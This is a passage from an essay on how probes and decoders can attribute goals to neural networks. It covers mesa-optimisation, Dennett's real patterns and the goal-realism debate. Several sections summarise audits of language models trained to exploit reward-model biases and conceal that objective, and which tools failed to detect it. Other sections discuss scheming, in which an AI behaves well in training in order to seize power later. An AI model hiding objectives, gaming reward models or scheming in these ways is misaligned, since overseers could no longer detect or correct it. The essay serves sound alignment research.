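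That leaves the objective of getting boxes onto targets. Some channels mark where the targets are, and positive activation spreads from them, so it is reasonable to call the strength of a path a rough score. But the same activations also make up the plan, and the competition between routes favours certain directions for reasons unrelated to reward. The aim is the same in every puzzle, so no probe of this one network could measure information about that aim. A more direct test would be to change only the channels that mark a target and see whether the network plans a new route to the false location. Until that test is done, it seems fair to say that the network searches for paths that connect boxes to targets and that a simple decoder can read both the targets and the paths, but it is less exact to say that the network has a value function.

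### Optimisation while reading a prompt

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt even though their weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, argue that small transformers do it by running an optimisation process of their own. They trained the transformers on artificial sequences in which a hidden rule turns each item into the next. In the simplest task the rule is a matrix, and it differs from one sequence to the next. The proposed mesa-objective is

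L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

where sₜ is an item in the sequence, Φ is a guess at the rule, and the sum runs over the steps seen so far. It measures how badly the guess would have predicted the sequence.

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, changes a guess in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and the first guess is Φ = 0, the slope of L is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so a step of size 0.2 changes the guess from 0 to 2. The prediction for the next item is then 2 × 4 = 8, which is right. A single layer of simplified attention can do the same calculation. It multiplies each item by the next one, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the current item and the step size, which gives 10 × 4 × 0.2 = 8.

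Trained one-layer networks of this kind implemented the calculation almost exactly. Deeper networks, including standard transformers, made almost the same errors as a more elaborate algorithm with one step per layer. This match is more convincing because the algorithm's settings were tuned to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers.

They also used linear probes. After the first layer, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the activations for the current one. The network needs the two together to relate each item to the one before it. Probes for the next item became steadily more accurate in later layers, particularly when the network had processed more of the sequence. We would expect that of any network that computes its answer gradually. A third kind of probe was trained to read the current item rescaled by a matrix computed from all the earlier ones,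 an intermediate step in the elaborate algorithm. It also did better in deeper layers, which is more specific evidence because the network never has to output that quantity.

None of these probes could have read the objective, because it is squared error in every sequence and so never varies. The layer in the worked example also computes only the step that reduces the error, not the error itself, which is 10 for the first guess. The objective is implicit in the arithmetic, much as the preference for short routes is implicit in the Sokoban network. A strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues would therefore not count this network as an optimiser, although "optimisation" is a good description of what it does.

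The same guess can also be described as Bayesian inference. If large values of Φ are penalised, the guess that minimises the error is also the most probable rule for an observer who expects rules to follow a bell curve. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that some researchers think transformers imitate gradient descent, while others think they carry out Bayesian inference about a hidden task. On these sequences the two methods may give the same answer, just as the coin and the end of the level coincided, in which case a probe for the answer cannot distinguish them. Probes for intermediate steps have a better chance, because different methods may reach the same answer through different steps.

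Changing the task gave better evidence about the mechanism, because the mechanism could then explain the networks' mistakes as well as their successes. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers questions and answers in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. Since the networks had learned to pair each item with the next, they also paired y₁ with x₂, which is meaningless. The researchers attribute a temporary worsening of predictions during in-context learning to such pairs. Ordinary least squares shows a similar pattern when applied to the same pairs. But as Taufeeque and colleagues note, fitting a line to data is not the behaviour of an agent, so this case provides little evidence about whether networks have goals concerning the world.

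### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. Reward models are networks that score answers during training in place of human judges. Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. We can think of each team as a decoder. The family of decoders it belongs to depends on what the team may see and do, and on what its members would think of trying.

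Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers that covered all but five of the biases. The model learned to exploit those five as well. Leaving out the five biases is equivalent to moving the coin, because it separates the objective of pleasing reward models from a collection of trained habits. The model had only read about these five, so it was also combining a goal with knowledge, as Abel and Ho would expect.

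After the model was trained further to hide the objective, methods that used only its output almost never revealed it. The researchers then tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One of the 20 features most active where the model begins its answers was also active on the words where the model exploited a bias, and on the documents about biases. But it was active on chemistry and other technical subjects too. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

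*AuditBench* tests this more systematically, using 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, continuing plain text, or generating a user's message | 34.5% to 35.0% |
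| The same three methods, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator has essentially the same access in the second and third rows, but the results are very different. It could in principle have written the varied prompts itself, but often it didn't. The results therefore depend on which decoders the investigator can actually find, rather than which ones it is allowed to use.

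The last row would be impossible for V-information, because optional ignorance prevents extra input from reducing it. Extra input could make the investigator do worse, because models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Tools that read or change activations helped with only some models. When researchers had instilled the behaviour through documents and used the weaker of two methods to train the model not to confess, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. They did not help with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Making that model generate users' messages exposed the behaviour in most runs, because the invented users said they worked for Anthropic. Most of the tools read activations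 from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour, and a decoder can't detect an objective that depends on a trigger until the trigger is present.

An apparent success of such a tool may also come from information that was available without it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rules truthfully, some gave no explanations, and some gave false ones. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and tried to predict others. For an ideal auditor, they prove that

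gain in accuracy from a tool ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the list of decisions already seen, and V is the model's explanation (not a decoder family). A tool that adds 0.02 nats of information (about 0.03 bits) can raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The bound uses Shannon information, so a tool that only rearranged what real auditors had already seen could still help them.

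When the explanations were truthful, reading them gave 81.8% accuracy, and no tool did better. When they were false, reading them gave 73.1%, slightly worse than ignoring them. Without explanations, the best tool, which traced how strongly each fact influenced the decision, raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. Most of the other tools made almost no difference, and Zhong and colleagues found a reason for this. For one of them, 47% of the variation in its scores depended on which fact was being scored, and whether the model's rule used that fact explained another 2%. For the best tool, these figures were 3% and 56%. The weaker tool's scores reflected the task rather than the decision, much as a probe may find an exit on an agent's map rather than the agent's goal.

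Auditors also have to decide what to ask. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a linear probe can detect whether a model has a misaligned objective but can't identify the objective. Its method instead trains models to report their own objectives. This allows a wider range of answers, but it makes the suspect model part of the decoder.

All these audits use models whose hidden behaviour somebody planted, and their results depend heavily on how it was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to have the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily four kinds of tool could find the quirk still varied widely. It was often harder to find when it had been part of the model's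 original preference training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire one. It was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a fixed linear decoder that applies a network's final output step to its earlier activations. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So a decoder can fail because training damaged the model in ways unrelated to the quirk. An audit that finds no hidden objective is informative only to the extent that the same tools have found known objectives in similarly trained models.

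## If goals depend on decoders, are they real?

The two-exit agent behaves identically in designs A and B, but linear decoders can read its destination only in A, because B stores it as the exclusive-or of two bits. One could conclude that goals exist only relative to an observer. Goals might instead be patterns that are there for anyone to find, or what a system's states mean might depend on the system itself. There may also be no goals beyond behaviour.

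### Goals relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, requires first choosing a reference frame. They take four properties of agents from earlier philosophical work and argue that each requires a choice by the observer.

| Property | What the observer chooses | In the two-exit agent |
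|---|---|---|
| Individuality: a boundary separates the agent from its surroundings | Where the boundary goes | Is the coin part of the agent? |
| Source of action: the agent causes its own actions | Which variables the causal model includes | If the model leaves out the coin, the choice of exit seems to start in the agent |
| Normativity: the agent has goals | Which goals count as meaningful | "Reach the coin's exit" fits, but so does "do whatever I do" |
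| Adaptivity: inputs affect outputs | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting | The exit varies, but the rule for choosing it never does |

Every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for useful explanations.

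Abel and colleagues call these commitments "arbitrary". Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then be a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. But a quantity can depend on a choice and still be objective. A car's speed, for example, is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its driver. Similarly, linear decoders get 0 bits about the exit from design B and decoders with a product term get 1 bit, and both figures hold whichever family an auditor prefers.

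Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a measure of goal-directedness cannot be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But a relation between two things can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock, for example, doesn't depend on who is looking. Their stronger argument is that goals can be divided very finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

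Physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, but Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, which weakens the comparison with speed. They also leave open how to choose a frame. Still, a choice of frame can be reasonable even if the system doesn't determine it. Someone deciding which exit to guard has good reason to describe the agent as heading for the coin's exit, but no reason to describe it as aiming to do whatever it does.

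Kagan and colleagues try to avoid frames by sorting systems into three classes. The first only reacts to inputs, the second has a memory but follows fixed rules, and the third changes its own rules as a result of what it has done. They propose that only systems in the third class can be agents. But they list on/off thermostats under the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, under the second. The two-exit agent is just as hard to place. It belongs in the second class if we describe its memory as a state that a fixed rule takes as input, but it looks more like the third if we describe the memory as a setting that changes how the agent responds to each corridor. So a system's class also seems to depend on how we describe it.

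### Goals as real patterns

Dennett offers a way to choose between descriptions. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his three ways of predicting a system. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics. One taking the design stance assumes that the system works as designed. One taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. For the two-exit agent, an observer could calculate the movement of every joint, trace how the memory controls the legs, or say that the agent wants to reach the coin's exit. The last description is by far the shortest, and it also applies in buildings with furniture in new places.

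In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains why the success of such descriptions is a fact about the world. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter, even if it has to list some wrong dots as exceptions. If 1% of the dots are wrong at random, the exceptions take about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, they take about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, the description saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it, whether or not anyone finds that description.

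The two-exit agent's goal is a pattern in how its exits relate to the coin. The exits alone are a random sequence with no pattern. But a list of 1,000 coin results and the 1,000 exits that followed takes 2,000 bits, and the rule "the exit is the one the coin picked" reduces this to little more than 1,000.

This is close to usable information. If Alice sends Bob the exits from N episodes, as in description-length probing, and also has to send a decoder f from family V, the agent's memory saves her about

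N × I_V(X→Y) − |f|

where X is the memory, Y is the exit and |f| is the length of the decoder in bits. In design B, a linear decoder saves nothing. If a decoder with a product term takes 20 bits to specify, it saves about 980 bits over 1,000 episodes. One difference is that usable information is an average over a distribution of cases, whereas, as The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of Dennett's essays, points out, Dennett considers a single signal.

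Dennett also puts no limit on the work needed to find or use a description. He counts the output of a pseudorandom generator as patterned because the program is short. A goal that a network stored in encrypted form could therefore be a real pattern and still be useless to an auditor. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse emphasizes interpretation instead, arguing that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can read the pattern from the system's physical states. Design B does well by this standard because its program needs only an exclusive-or, while Putnam's rock does badly because its decoder is a list of everything that happened.

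Two observers can still find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next. They could also disagree about the two-exit agent whose steering jams on wet days and sends it north. Jones says the agent wants the coin's exit, and mispredicts one time in ten if a fifth of days are wet. Brown says it wants the coin's exit on dry days and the north exit on wet ones, and always predicts correctly. Most people would still agree with Jones about the goal and call the wet-day behavior a fault.

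Dennett goes further, arguing that two interpretations of a person could be equally reliable over the long run and yet disagree even about whether she will kill herself. If one turns out to be right, supporters of the other can treat that case as noise, as both sides do with their other mistakes. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs. He admits that details from just before the event would favour one of them, but using those details means giving up the intentional stance for a much more laborious one. The extra work seems less of an obstacle with neural networks, because researchers can record every activation. Examining the two-exit agent's steering would reveal the jam, but compactness still cannot distinguish a maximiser from the matching minimiser.

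A system can also show a pattern in its behaviour without having a matching structure inside. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them. Dennett replies that a system can follow a sensible rule without representing it, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes, which exists only in the timing of its plans, may be an example.

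### The system as its own reader

Another way to reduce the observer's role is to ask how the system uses its own states. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that neuroscientists often study how an experimenter could interpret recorded brain activity, when the main question is how the rest of the brain could interpret it.

In the loosest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) describes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a more demanding standard, requiring that the system be able to use the information in a way that suits its content. A map of Toronto would meet this standard for someone who can use it to find their way around the city, but not for someone who could only use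 it to soak up spilled milk, because that doesn't use its information about the streets.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) calls information usable if a network's later layers can easily extract it to solve the task, and estimates this by training a separate network built from the same operations. As with the architectural bottleneck principle, the result shows what such layers could extract, but not whether they do extract it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites a finding that researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

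To find out what the two-exit agent actually extracts from its memory, we need only one decoder, the stage that turns memory into steps with the weights it already has. In both designs, this stage sorts the four possible memories into two groups, one for each exit, regardless of which probe an auditor chooses. By contrast, nothing in Putnam's rock reads the rock's state at 12:03 and acts on it. The agent's use of its memory seems to me the best reason to say that design B has its destination in memory, although linear probes miss it. But the grouping doesn't show whether a group means "seek north" or "avoid south", which depends on what the agent would do elsewhere.

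The more serious problem is deciding where the system ends. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on the activity. Suppose the agent in design B keeps its first bit in memory and writes its second on a note that it consults as it walks. Each bit alone is independent of the exit, so an observer who counts only the agent's body as the system will find no information about the exit, even if every decoder is allowed, while one who includes the note will find one bit.

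We could count everything the agent reads and acts on as part of the system, but that would include a stranger it asks for directions. We could count only what the agent writes itself, but someone else might edit the note. The best boundary depends on the question. We should include the note if we want to know where the agent is going today, but treat it as an outside instruction if we want to know how the agent would respond to a different note. We face the same choice with a language model that keeps written notes or calls other programs, and each version of the question has a definite answer.

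A system's surroundings can also help determine what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. The later stages of its processing would read "yellow" from its internal states, and only the mouse's environment makes this a search for cheese.

### The dispute over goal realism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use "goal realism" for the view that goals explain behaviour and are more fundamental than it. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

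Their target is an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later gain power and pursue its own aims. Joe Carlsmith set out a "counting argument" for expecting this. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, but a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. If there are more possible schemers, training might seem more likely to produce one.

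Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the 100 million possible pairs wrong. Belrose and Pope blame the error on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

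Belrose and Pope discuss goal realism to rule out a possible defence of counting goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer restricts the principle of indifference to variables that explain the others. If an AI had a "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour, one could perhaps count goals without counting behaviours. Belrose and Pope answer that a separate slot is an inefficient design, since the rest of the network would have to be ready for any goal, and that even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan would exploit a flaw in the classifier, but the planner would not start blackmailing administrators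 to prevent lawsuits. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The two-exit agent supports only part of this. Its memory is a small goal slot, because changing the right bit sends the agent to the other exit. So its current destination does explain its steps. But its standing policy of going to the coin's exit isn't stored in a slot. That policy consists in how the agent's parts connect, and reductionism fits it better. Whether a large network has slots for its lasting aims is an empirical question. Critics also replied that people, at least, often act because of goals they explicitly represent, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York. Belrose answered that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", needed only by readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference.

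Other replies defended counting. A commenter on the post argued for counting programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of functions. If a function takes L bits of an n-bit program to specify, the other bits can take any value, so 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ programs compute it. Shortening the specification by one bit doubles that number. Addition is far simpler than an arbitrary table of sums, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise. The commenter thought it still favours scheming, because "have some goal or other" is a shorter specification than "be helpful", but granted that deception takes extra computation, which might count against it. Counting programs repairs the argument's logic, but the conclusion then depends on how closely training resembles a random choice among short programs, and nobody has shown that the resemblance is close.

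*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the line. Similarly, if goals depend on a description, so does the number of goals. One observer of the two-exit agent might consider four candidate goals, while another might count every possible list of exits as a goal. The post's author nevertheless told a commenter that counting arguments provide some evidence, though the evidence is weaker the less they reflect how training works.

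That seems a fairer conclusion than 0.1%. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't change the other reasons to expect it or not. Reductionism doesn't make scheming impossible either, because behaving well until an opportunity arises would be dangerous even if it were only a pattern.

### A test that realists and relativists can share

People who disagree about what goals are can still agree on how to check a claim about one. McAllister identifies two criteria in Dennett's account of real patterns. One is economy of description, and the other is projectability, meaning that a pattern extends to new cases. For goals, a practical version would be:

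- The attribution stays the same as the decoder family varies within reason.
- It predicts what the system does in new situations, including after someone changes its internal state.

A reasonable family of decoders should be able to compute at least what the system's own later stages compute, but should not be able to work out the answer without the system. Linear decoders are too weak for design B by this standard, because the agent itself computes an exclusive-or. Every richer family that includes the product term can decode the exit. This stability is not enough by itself to show that the exit is the agent's goal, since the same families can decode the exit that the coin did not pick just as reliably. But the prediction that the agent will head for that other exit fails in the first episode. Putnam's decoder gives no prediction about the rock after its list of states runs out.

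New situations can also separate goals that used to coincide. "Reach the coin's exit" and "avoid the other exit" predict the same behaviour in a building with two exits. If builders add a third exit close to the agent, the second goal would let the agent use it. A maximiser and the matching minimiser would still behave the same way in every building. Belrose and Pope note that a difference in goals that never affects behaviour has no practical consequences, though a realist may still insist that only one of the two descriptions is true.

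In comments on jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the intentional stance's success so far does not show that it will work in circumstances unlike any observed, such as those in which an AI could cause human extinction. jbkjr replied that one can also require the description to hold in new circumstances, but that it probably will only if it reflects the processes that produce the behaviour. Shah agreed. For example, an observer who had watched the two-exit agent only on dry days would expect it to follow the coin in the rain. Only someone who had looked at the steering would know to expect it at the north exit.
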